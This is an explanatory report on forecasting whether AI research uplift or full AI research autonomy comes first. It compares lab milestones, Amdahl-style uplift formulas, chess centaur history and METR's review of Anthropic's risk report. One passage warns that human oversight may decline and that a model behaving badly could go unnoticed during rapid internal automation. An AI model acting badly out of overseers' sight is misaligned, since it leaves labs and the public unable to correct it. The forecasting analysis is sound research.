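# Forecasting Whether AI Research Uplift or Full AI Research Autonomy Arrives First

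## What uplift and autonomy mean, and why their order is disputed

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Uplift is how much more productive AI makes human researchers, for instance by writing their code. Autonomy means AI does the research itself, with nobody needed to choose the question, run the experiment or judge the answer. Forecasters disagree about how large uplift will get before autonomy arrives, and about how long the period between the two will last.

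### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day, and only a handful of companies build them. The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so researchers test ideas on small models first and carry the successful ones over to larger models. They propose a change, such as a different mix of training data, write the code to test it, run the experiment on a cluster of chips, and interpret the results. Finally, the company's leaders commit a large share of its computing power to a training run that includes the change.

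*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. The report also ranks the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate, starting with the easiest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, generating ideas, and finally strategy and leadership.

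Most AI research is incremental engineering, according to *Automating AI Research* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark describes a loop in which researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, fix it, and scale again. Ideas on the order of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives a similar picture with an illustrative lab of 1,000 technical staff, where 800 work on small efficiency gains and 200 look for new paradigms. Even in the search for new paradigms, the essay adds, a researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading management to give it computing power.

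### One small project, done two ways

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns mathematics better if the harder problems come late in training. She trains two small models on the same problems, one in random order and the other from easiest to hardest, and compares their scores. The project takes her 40 hours (all figures are invented): 4 to define the question and design the test, 20 to write the code, 8 to monitor the runs and 8 to interpret the results.

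Suppose an AI assistant cuts her coding to 2 hours and the minding to 1. Her uplift on coding is tenfold, but the whole project still takes 15 hours, so her uplift on research labour is about 2.7. If the training occupies the chips for three days either way, the time she waits for an answer falls by an even smaller factor. That is one reason forecasters use a separate term, the progress multiplier, for the pace of AI capability progress divided by what the pace would be without AI help. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to a task, to coding or to all research labour.

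In the autonomous version, the AI chooses the research question itself. It goes through last month's results and decides that the ordering of training problems is more promising to study than fifty other candidates. It writes the code and runs the test. The model trained on sorted problems scores higher, and the AI has to notice that the gain comes from a few test questions that had leaked into the training data. It reruns the comparison on clean data and decides whether the change belongs in the next large run. A person may well be watching, but the work is autonomous because it would go just as well without her.

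An AI that does everything except the start and end of a research project is not fully autonomous. Clark describes an Anthropic experiment in which a researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction in AI safety research, and the agents then worked alone and beat the baseline Anthropic's staff had designed. Choosing the direction was a human-only task here, meaning one that AI cannot yet do acceptably, and the result has not yet carried over to a production model. AI can provide a great deal of uplift while any human-only task remains, but full autonomy requires that none do.

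### The terms forecasters use

The researcher herself chose which experiments to run at the start of her project and judged what their results meant at the end. Both tasks take a skill called research taste, which is the most important factor in this dispute and the hardest to measure. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for ideation or strategy.

Forecasters therefore rely on quantities they can measure. One is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, and the AI may finish much faster. Clark's summary of the best-known series, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, puts the time horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The tasks also tend to be tidy. Toner and colleagues warn that evaluations badly under-represent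 "messy" work, where the instructions are vague, other people are involved or success is hard to score, and a lot of research is like that.

A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, so an index uses the overlap between easy and hard tests to put old and new models on one scale. The research institute Epoch AI publishes an index called the ECI, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

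Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a quarter of the computation, the same chips supply four times the effective compute. One lab's human researchers achieve about a fourfold gain in a year, according to a figure that Hyperdimensional takes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company can therefore gain effective compute without buying more chips, and this is the main way faster research leads to better models.

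### Where the word "centaur" comes from

The period when people and AI do much better research together than either could alone is called the centaur phase, a name that comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could use a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them the two drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed the difference to the computers, which had wiped out his advantage in calculation. Players came to call such a human-computer team a centaur. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted any combination of people and machines, and the teams dominated even the strongest computers. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers, who beat grandmasters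 because they were better at directing their programs.

The teams' lead was smaller than that story suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan compared 850 team performances from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines playing alone, using a later engine to judge the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the later engine's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the engines on average error size.

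Then the engines got better. The Washington Times (2016) reported that players drew 87 percent of the games in one world championship final of correspondence chess, a slow form of the game that permits engines. The new champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, still credited his patience in feeding the computer more good ideas than his opponent did. A year later, an unaided engine won a freestyle event and the best centaur came third. With two wins and fourteen draws, Jon Edwards took the correspondence title in the final that ended in 2022. Edwards (2023) admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of those wins came from a clerical error. Excluding one competitor who lost 13 games, 116 of the remaining 120 games in that final were draws. Some of this may reflect near-perfect play, but it does mean that the human half of the team had almost stopped affecting the result.

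Computers have even taken over the job of deciding which chess program to trust. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed to a system that combines up to ten chess AIs with different strategies and switches between them when it gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero alone, the program it was built from.

Amodei, using chess as a precedent, thinks software engineering is now in a centaur phase that may be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. Chess suggests that the phase will end, but not obviously that it will be brief, since more than a decade separates the amateurs' win from the engine's. Chess is also an awkward guide to research because its rules are fixed. The human's share of the work could only shrink, whereas research can create kinds of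 work that nobody was doing before.

### Three possible orders

Some uplift has already arrived, before full autonomy. One machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal tools to produce around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, and Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI slowed developers down. Still, hardly anyone now disputes some gain, and METR thinks an uplift above twofold is plausible for Anthropic's researchers. It is still unclear how large uplift will become before autonomy arrives, and how long that will take.

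One camp expects a centaur phase, with people directing AI, to last for years because, it argues, the higher-level parts of research are hard to automate. According to Hyperdimensional, models at the start of 2026 were unreliable at running experiments over several days and would "often fall down altogether" at producing interesting hypotheses. Dividing scarce computing power among rival projects involves office politics, which looks much harder to automate than coding. This camp therefore pictures one good researcher directing many automated juniors. Toner and colleagues describe two ways this arrangement could last. In the first, based on Amdahl's law from computer science, the parts of research that AI does not speed up limit the overall pace, so people stay involved and the speed-up stays moderate. In the second, which they call the expanding pie, progress keeps requiring new kinds of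 contribution that AI cannot yet make. Anyone who expects a long phase of large uplift needs the second version, because it allows very fast progress while people remain central.

The other camp expects full autonomy to follow large uplift within months, because uplift speeds up the work of removing the remaining obstacles. If the last human-only tasks would take two years to automate at the ordinary pace, they would take about five months at five times that pace. Toner and colleagues sketch a version in which AI first adds perhaps 20 percent to research productivity, then multiplies it by 10, 100 and 1,000, with each bottleneck resolved soon after it appears. Clark gives a reason to think the last tasks are within reach. He grants that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but says it may not have to, since the field mostly advances by the scale-and-fix loop and AI is already good at the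 parts of that loop. The argument is weakest in assuming that the remaining tasks resemble those already automated. AI may have taken over the tasks that were easiest to specify and score, in which case its quick progress on them is little evidence about the rest. The estimate of months also applies only once uplift has become large. Clark thinks AI is already speeding up researchers massively, and his own dates for full autonomy still leave room for a couple of years in between.

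A third possibility is that autonomy arrives before progress has sped up much. This could happen because AI's skills are uneven, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A model that codes brilliantly but has poor judgement might speed a lab up only modestly. If good judgement comes with the next model or two, the lab goes almost directly from modest help to full autonomy. It could also happen because research labour was never the main constraint. In one of Hyperdimensional's more pessimistic cases, human researchers had already been finding most of the worthwhile efficiency gains, and a vast automated workforce raises the yearly gain by only a fifth. AI could then be doing all of the research while the pace barely changed. The uplift seen so far doesn't rule this order out, because a researcher can work twice as fast without the field moving anything like twice as fast.

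Evidence will be slow to settle the dispute. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away facts that didn't fit its view. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics attributed this to limited general intelligence, while people expecting fast progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix.

### Why the order matters

The order determines how much warning there is and how long people remain part of the work. If the centaur phase lasts years, researchers will still be reading results and choosing directions, so they have a chance to notice a model behaving badly, and outsiders could track rising uplift as a warning sign. If it lasts only months, there is little time to act on that sign. If autonomy comes before any acceleration, the sign never appears, and a government waiting for AI progress to speed up would wait too long,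 though slower progress afterwards would make up for some of the lost time.

Keeping people in the loop does not guarantee safety. Toner and colleagues expect oversight to decline well before full automation, as output grows, time for review shrinks and competition pushes companies to move fast. METR (2026) similarly objected that the research-automation argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, much of that acceleration could happen without outsiders seeing it.

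## Choosing milestones that can be dated

Forecasting which comes first requires two events that can each be dated. "Large uplift" and "full autonomy" cannot be dated until someone specifies how large the uplift must be, at which company, for how long, and on whose evidence. These choices alone can determine the answer, because a small enough uplift is certain to come before autonomy and a large enough one probably comes after it.

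### Three quantities that people call a speed-up

Forecasters often quote a speed-up on one task as though it were an uplift to all research labour, or even a progress multiplier.

Code output can grow much more than research labour or the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates what that might imply by assuming that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) then raises the eightfold gain to the power of one half, coding's share of the time, so the uplift to research labour is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't increase.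 Kwa borrows an estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so progress would be 2.8^0.55, or about 1.77, times as fast. Kwa thinks wordier code probably inflates the eightfold figure.

Changes in speed and value differ too. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median change of 3x in their speed and 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Figures for single tasks vary even more. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives savings of roughly 1.5x to 13x for seven of its staff, but only on work they did with a coding agent.

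A labour uplift of 10 can also mean either that each researcher works ten times as fast or that the lab has ten times as many researchers. Extra researchers are worth less than extra speed, since many of them will duplicate each other's work. For coding, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats making coders ten times as fast as roughly equal to having a hundred times as many. The group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now calls the progress multiplier "AI R&D uplift", so a reader who compares its older and newer forecasts has to check which quantity each figure describes.

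### Milestones for autonomy

The Automated Coder is the earliest milestone on the path that the AI Futures Project describes. Under the August 2026 definition, the leading AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to test this, so a judge has to estimate the result. The December 2025 definition is more specific. It removes every human coder from a lab of that date and gives the AI 5% of the lab's computing power. The AI qualifies if the project goes as fast as it would with human coders working without AI. An AI can meet this standard even if human coders could still add something to its work. The group dates the milestone by extrapolating coding uplift. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guesses that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20x, while the group's full model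 gives 32x.

A Superhuman AI Researcher must pass the same coding test and also match the research taste the lab would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. It gets another 1% of the lab's computing power for this. Taste is harder to verify than coding, which leaves a record of working software, because judging taste requires knowing how experiments nobody ran would have turned out. Dating this milestone would require evidence from something like the evaluation P-Zero Research is preparing, which scores taste on problems with checkable answers.

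Clark defines "no-human-involved" research as a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Because "could plausibly" describes a capability, two fair-minded judges could disagree for years about whether a system had met the definition. Clark also describes a milestone that is easier to check, a model that trains its successor end to end, and expects to see it first with small models because frontier models cost far more and take many people to build. A forecasting question should therefore specify the successor's size. It should also specify how good the successor has to be, because an AI without original ideas might pass Clark's test and still not match a lab's best researchers.

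Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first described the company's two milestones in October 2025 as an "intern-level AI research assistant" and "a legitimate AI researcher" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has reached this goal by its own measurements, but outsiders can't check the claim against the definition, which sets no success rate and no limit on how often a person may step in. The second milestone, an automated AI researcher, is supposed to advance deep learning and alignment "under human supervision", and OpenAI gives no test for it. The company could meet this goal while still relying on people to choose what to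 study, so its target date isn't a forecast of full autonomy.

The last milestone is the point when AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research. It comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, who assumes that the share of tasks AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it. At 99%, people concentrate on the remaining 1%, which in his model is like having 100 times as many people. Progress speeds up far less than that, and with computing power held fixed, his parameter ranges imply a pace about 1.6 to 5 times what it would be with no automation.

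To judge whether the 99% threshold has been met, somebody has to list the tasks and weight them, perhaps by the hours people spent on each before AI. Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research could serve as the list, since it covers everything from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. But the work will change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) points out that automation could shift people towards checking that AI designed and ran its experiments correctly. A list from before AI would include little of that checking, so a lab could score 99% on it while its staff remained busy.

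### Acceleration without autonomy

METR objected in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report that progress could speed up a great deal before full automation. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating it fully. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

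METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the counterexample of a lab where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only set the overall direction. The lab isn't autonomous, because it still has a task that only humans do, but its models might improve enormously faster.

METR also criticized the survey because its lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered both employees who thought replacement almost impossible and those who put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option below 1%. Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer, Anthropic followed up with them, and one never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own evaluations and on the months Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without credible reports of it automating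 a dangerous field of science.

METR published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's report as it stood and one that allowed for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Those changes corrected the count of survey answers and added the word "modest" to the description of the tool improvements. METR dropped the two corresponding complaints but kept its main objection, which was about acceleration. That objection is reasonable, because if the worry is how fast AI improves, a forecaster has to ask about the pace as well as who does the work.

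### Milestones for uplift

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to what its models can do, includes a milestone for the pace of AI progress. Version 3 described it as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". When Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, it acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity per researcher. By the formula Kwa uses, doubling researchers' output makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress takes a labour uplift of about 3.5 times.

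In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was well short of a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress. By August, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic had concluded in a new risk report that the pace had not yet doubled, but with less confidence than before.

"Sustained" matters because models improve in jumps. Suppose that progress without AI help ran at 15 points a year on the ECI, roughly the current rate in the AI Futures Project's model. Doubling that pace for a year would add 15 extra points, but doubling it for three months would add fewer than four, and one unusually good release could add that many by luck. The AI Futures Project ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored above Anthropic's long-term trend. When the group corrected for this, its estimate of the doubling time for coding uplift (strictly, uplift minus one) rose from about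 two months to three and a half. A year is a sensible minimum for a question about progress, though nobody could then confirm the milestone until a year after the speedup begins.

"AI-attributable" is harder, because labs keep buying chips. Kwa works through a case where a lab's computing power grows eightfold in two years while research labour gets an uplift of 3.5. Progress would then be about 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling, and the extra computing power for the rest. Comparing the new pace with the old one would therefore give AI far too much credit. The proper comparison is with the same lab, with the same chips but no AI for its staff, and nobody can observe that lab. Even when METR (2026) ran a later randomised trial of AI's effect on developers, the people and tasks with the most to gain tended to drop out, which hid the true speed-up. Anyone writing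 a question about attribution therefore has to specify whose estimate counts.

### How the pairing decides the order

The same formula gives a rough conversion between the milestones. With computing power fixed, a progress multiplier of 2 requires a labour uplift of 3.5, a multiplier of 3 requires 7.4, and a multiplier of 10 requires about 66. If coding were half the work and nothing else sped up, an Automated Coder with a coding uplift of 20 would multiply research labour by about 4.5 and the speed of progress by about 2.3. These inputs are guesses by different forecasters, and nobody has tested the formula at such extremes, so the order in the table is tentative wherever the numbers are close.

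| Uplift milestone | Autonomy milestone | Probably first | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x labour uplift | Any of them | Uplift | Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is already about 2.5x |
| 2x progress multiplier | OpenAI's research intern | Intern | OpenAI claims to have it; Anthropic says its own pace has not doubled |
| 2x progress multiplier | Successor trained end to end by a small model | Unclear | A small demonstration need not speed up a frontier lab |
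| 2x progress multiplier | Automated Coder | Uplift, narrowly | Automated coding alone would give about 2.3x |
| 3x progress multiplier | Automated Coder | Automated Coder | Reaching 3x first would take large gains outside coding |
| 3x progress multiplier | 99% automation | Unclear | Kwa's ranges imply 1.6x to 5x at that point |
| 3x progress multiplier | Superhuman AI Researcher | Uplift | Automated coding plus better research taste should pass 3x, unless computing power runs short |
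| 10x progress multiplier | Superhuman AI Researcher | Superhuman AI Researcher | 10x takes a labour uplift of about 66, and limited computing power may prevent it altogether |

Two people can therefore expect the same future and give opposite answers. Someone who pairs 2x with the Superhuman AI Researcher will report that uplift came first and a centaur phase followed, while someone who pairs 10x with the Automated Coder will report that autonomy came first. The best pair for the dispute about the centaur phase is probably 3x and the Superhuman AI Researcher, because automated coding alone would give less than a 3x multiplier, and no part of the research needs people once there is a Superhuman AI Researcher.

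### A template, and the usual mistakes

A question that somebody can resolve needs roughly these blanks:

> Before [date], will [named companies] reach [milestone, with the quantity and its size], compared with [the same lab without AI help], for at least [duration], according to [a named source or panel]? The milestone's date is [the first day of the period, or the first internal use]. If a company or government deliberately halts development, the question [continues or becomes void].

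A question on uplift might be: "Before 2030, will Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI begin a 12-month period in which its models improve three times as fast as they would with the same chips and staff but no AI, in the median estimate of five named judges?" The question on autonomy would use the same companies, judges and deadline, but ask whether a lab has an AI that could run all its research, including choosing projects, with no loss of pace if every human researcher stopped work. The judges should see several measures, because no single one is enough. They could draw on those that Chan and colleagues propose, such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and how spending divides between people and machines.

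The most common mistake is to count activity as progress. OpenAI warns that its overall pace will probably increase less than its figures for code and experiments. Lines of code are especially misleading, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

Forecasters can also use a time horizon as a proxy for autonomy. METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or only with a manager's feedback. This question has no right answer, because none of METR's test tasks involves interacting with a person. The AI Futures Project also doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

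Question writers also leave the date vague. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. That six-week gap hardly matters to a forecast for the 2030s, but it matters a great deal if the centaur phase might last only a few months. The year-long test for uplift causes a bigger distortion. If a lab doubles its pace in January and has an Automated Coder by July, uplift came first, but dating uplift from the end of the test year would put the Automated Coder first.

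Many forecasting questions don't mention deliberate delay. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but in 2026 OpenAI responded to a security incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. If a question doesn't address such pauses, forecasters have to predict company policy and politics as well as technology, so comparing their answers with the AI Futures Project's dates would be misleading.

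## Calculating the uplift that partial automation can give

After choosing the milestones, a forecaster needs to estimate how much uplift AI can give while people still do part of the work. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, it moved its date for the full automation of coding three to five years later, in significant part because it now expected smaller speed-ups before that point.

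### Amdahl's law for research labour

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a computer program when only part of it runs faster. The same reasoning works for a research project. Suppose the project used to take a person one unit of time, and AI now does a share f of that work s times faster. AI's part takes f/s and the person's part still takes 1 − f. Uplift is the old time divided by the new time:

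uplift = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The share f is measured in hours of human work before AI, so a task that took a week counts for more than one that took a minute. The researcher who studied the order of training problems spent 28 of her 40 hours on coding and monitoring, so f was 0.7. AI cut those 28 hours to 3, so s was about 9.3, and the formula gives an uplift of 2.7, the same as adding up her hours. If AI did the coding and monitoring instantly, she would still have 12 hours of other work, and the uplift would be 3.3.

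If AI does 90% of the work five times faster, the person's part takes 10% of the original time and AI's part takes 18%. The total is 28%, so the uplift is about 3.6 times. AI's part takes most of that time, and a faster AI would help more than one that could do more of the tasks. With unlimited AI speed, the uplift would be 10 times.

| Share of work AI does | AI 5 times faster | AI 20 times faster | AI speed unlimited |
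|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7x | 1.9x | 2x |
| 90% | 3.6x | 6.9x | 10x |
| 95% | 4.2x | 10.3x | 20x |
| 99% | 4.8x | 16.8x | 100x |

In the last column, going from 90% to 95% doubles the uplift because it halves the work left for people, from 10% of the original to 5%. Very large uplift can therefore only come late, when AI does nearly everything.

Forecasters mostly use the last column. In Kwa's timelines model at METR, AI never delays the tasks it can do, because it either works much faster than a person or runs many copies in parallel. This assumption is reasonable for writing code but less so for an experiment that has to run for three days, though that experiment is limited by computing power rather than labour.

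### How uplift grows as capability rises

AI does not take over all research tasks at the same level of ability, because its skill profile is jagged. Give each task a threshold on a capabilities index, the score at which AI can do that task acceptably. The share of work AI can do at a given score c is then the share of work whose threshold lies below c. If most thresholds lie near the middle and fewer lie at the extremes, the share traces an S-shaped curve. The usual choice is a logistic curve:

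f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − c0)/w))

Here c0 is the score at which AI can do half the work, and w is the width of the curve. The share left to people is 1 − f, which works out as 1 / (1 + e^((c − c0)/w)). With unlimited AI speed, uplift is one divided by that share, so

uplift − 1 = e^((c − c0)/w)

At the midpoint, the right-hand side is 1, so the uplift is 2. Uplift minus one doubles with every further 0.69w points of capability. It therefore grows exponentially if capability rises by a steady number of points a year, even though capability itself isn't rising any faster. The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus one for coding. Subtracting one isolates the AI's contribution, because an AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1.

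The width w is the spread in difficulty between the tasks AI takes over early and those it takes over late. On a logistic curve, AI can do 10% of the work at 2.2w below the midpoint and 90% at 2.2w above it. If w is 5 points, those two levels are 22 points apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the ECI's recent pace of 15 points a year. If w is 15, they are 66 points apart, or more than four years. An AI that can do half of research is therefore close to being able to do almost all of it if the spread is narrow, but if the spread is wide, it may be very good at the easy half for years while people do the rest.

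Raising uplift from 2x to 20x means raising automation from 50% to 95%. Uplift minus one rises from 1 to 19, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so this increase takes 2.94w points.

| Width w | Points from 2x to 20x | Years at 15 points a year | Years at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 29.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 44.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

A wide spread alone can therefore make the centaur phase last for years, even if progress doubles in speed along the way. A forecast of only a few months requires both a narrow spread and faster progress, which uplift itself may cause.

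Estimates of w are still guesses. Kwa, at METR, assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to take AI from 50% of research tasks to 73%, a step of one w. If effective compute kept growing at his model's initial rate of about 13-fold a year, going from 2x to 20x uplift would take between 1.7 and 4.8 years. The two inputs that most delay his date for 99% automation are w and how quickly further efficiency gains get harder to find.

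Kokotajlo's median estimate in the AI Futures Project's update is that uplift minus one doubles every five months for coding. Uplift would then rise from 2x to 20x in 21 months, and at 15 points a year, w would be about 9. This is towards the fast end of Kwa's range, which makes sense because coding tasks probably resemble each other more than research tasks as a whole do.

Better data could narrow the range. Kwa suggests running uplift studies repeatedly, having older models attempt tasks people now give to newer ones, and listing what gets automated each year.

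The logistic curve is a guess too. Kwa chose it because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and because it fits an intuition that, past the halfway point, each step in capability takes over a constant fraction of the remaining work. The choice hardly matters for the climb from 2x to 20x, since a bell curve of thresholds with the same standard deviation reaches 95% at nearly the same score. It matters more near the top, where the logistic curve reaches 99.9% at 6.9w above the midpoint and the bell curve at 5.6w. Real research might also have a clump of very hard tasks at the end that neither curve allows for. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting that determines whether coding has a long tail of tasks that AI masters late or is automated almost all at once.

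### Why a ceiling of 100% never gives autonomy

A logistic curve that levels off at exactly 100% approaches full automation but never reaches it, so some human-only work remains at every level of capability. Uplift still reaches 100x at 4.6w above the midpoint and 1,000x at 6.9w. A forecaster who uses this curve assumes from the start that full autonomy never comes. Kwa does this deliberately to keep his model conservative.

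The AI Futures Project puts the ceiling for coding above 100% because it considers it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding task. The default ceiling is 105%, according to METR. An AI can't do more than 100% of the work, but the extra 5% makes the curve cross 100% at a finite level of capability, after which no coding is left for people.

With a 105% ceiling, the curve crosses 100% at 3.1w above the point where AI does half the work and 0.75w above the point where it does 95%. The growth rate of uplift minus one is also no longer constant, and keeps rising as the last human tasks disappear. If w = 15 and progress is 15 points a year, AI would go from doing half the work to doing all of it in about three years, and would be above 95% for only the last nine months.

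Kwa calls the 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary", and the choice has a large effect. The share of work left to humans would take 4.6w to fall from half to none if the ceiling were 101%, and 1.9w if it were 120%. It is hard to tell from early uplift data which ceiling is right, because the curves separate mainly near the top. The forecast date of autonomy therefore depends partly on judgement, even if the uplift trend is well measured.

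A reader raised a related objection in a comment on the AI Futures Project's forecast. The reader pointed out that multiplying the output of zero human coders gives zero, however large the multiplier, so evidence that AI can work without people should count for much more than evidence of speed-ups. This is a fair warning against inferring autonomy from an uplift figure. The group would have to reply that the two are linked, because uplift can become very large only if few tasks are left for humans. That link depends on the assumptions behind Amdahl's law.

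### When the assumptions fail

Applying Amdahl's law to a lab assumes that people move to whatever work remains. In Kwa's model they all do, immediately and without any loss of productivity. Suppose a lab has 70 people who write and run code and 30 who choose experiments and interpret results, and AI takes over everything the 70 do. If all 70 can do the others' job, 100 people do that job instead of 30, or 3.3 times as many. If only half can, 65 people do it, or 2.2 times as many. If none can, the lab produces no more than before.

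Extra people also add less than extra speed would. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule for coders, having 3.3 times as many people is like having the same people work 1.8 times as fast. Both problems lower uplift without changing when AI will be able to do the last task, so autonomy would arrive after less acceleration than the formula predicts.

Partial substitution between tasks can raise the uplift. A lab with nearly free coding can test forty mediocre ideas instead of waiting for a senior researcher to pick the best one. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, extra coding can't make up for a shortage of other work, and the uplift follows Amdahl's law. At one, it follows the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa applied to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code.

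The uplift depends heavily on the elasticity. In the earlier case, where coding is half of research labour and becomes 20 times faster, the uplift of 4.5x to all research labour assumed an elasticity of one. An elasticity of zero gives only 1.9x, and an elasticity of one-third, which the AI Futures Project uses between different coding tasks, gives 2.3x.

The size of the uplift can change the order of milestones. Greenblatt estimates that an uplift of 4.5 more than doubles the pace of progress, while an uplift of 1.9 makes it only 1.4 times as fast. The pace would therefore double slightly before an Automated Coder arrives if the uplift is 4.5, but after it if the uplift is 1.9. In the logistic model, an elasticity of one-third lets people reach 20x uplift when AI does 86% of the work instead of 95%. Large uplift then comes sooner while the date of full autonomy doesn't change, so the centaur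 phase is longer.

AI can also be worth using on a task it does worse than a person, if it is cheap enough. If an AI needs ten attempts to match one human attempt, and attempts cost almost nothing, the lab will still use it. The formula leaves this out because it assigns each task either to AI or to a person. Including it raises uplift early on and also makes autonomy arrive sooner, since AI can get the last tasks done before it can do them well.

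The AI Futures Project makes this correction by judgement. Its full model leaves out this inefficient use of AI, so Kokotajlo dates the Automated Coder to when uplift reaches 20x, instead of the model's 32x. If uplift doubles every five months, the lower figure brings the milestone forward by about three and a half months.

Ten cheap attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one is right. Checking takes human time, which the basic formula omits. Say that checking AI's work takes a fraction r of the time a person would have needed to do it. The formula becomes

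uplift = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + f × r)

With f at 0.9, unlimited speed and r at a tenth, checking reduces uplift from 10x to 5.3x. Even if AI did every task except the checking, uplift would stop at 10x. Checking has less effect at earlier stages. At 50% automation, the same checking reduces uplift only from 2x to 1.8x, so a forecaster who extrapolates from early uplift will miss most of the effect. Checking also delays autonomy, because humans must do it until AI can do it reliably.

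### What happened when coding got faster

Two large studies tested whether human work limits the gains from AI in ordinary software development. In both, AI sped up the early steps of the development process much more than the late ones. Neither study was about frontier labs.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records of their activity and Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI coding tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because someone who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They then followed both for 30 weeks after the adoption date.

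Gains shrank at every step towards a finished product. With all the tools together, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, showed a sharper contrast, raising lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes ready for review) by 65% and releases by 20%.

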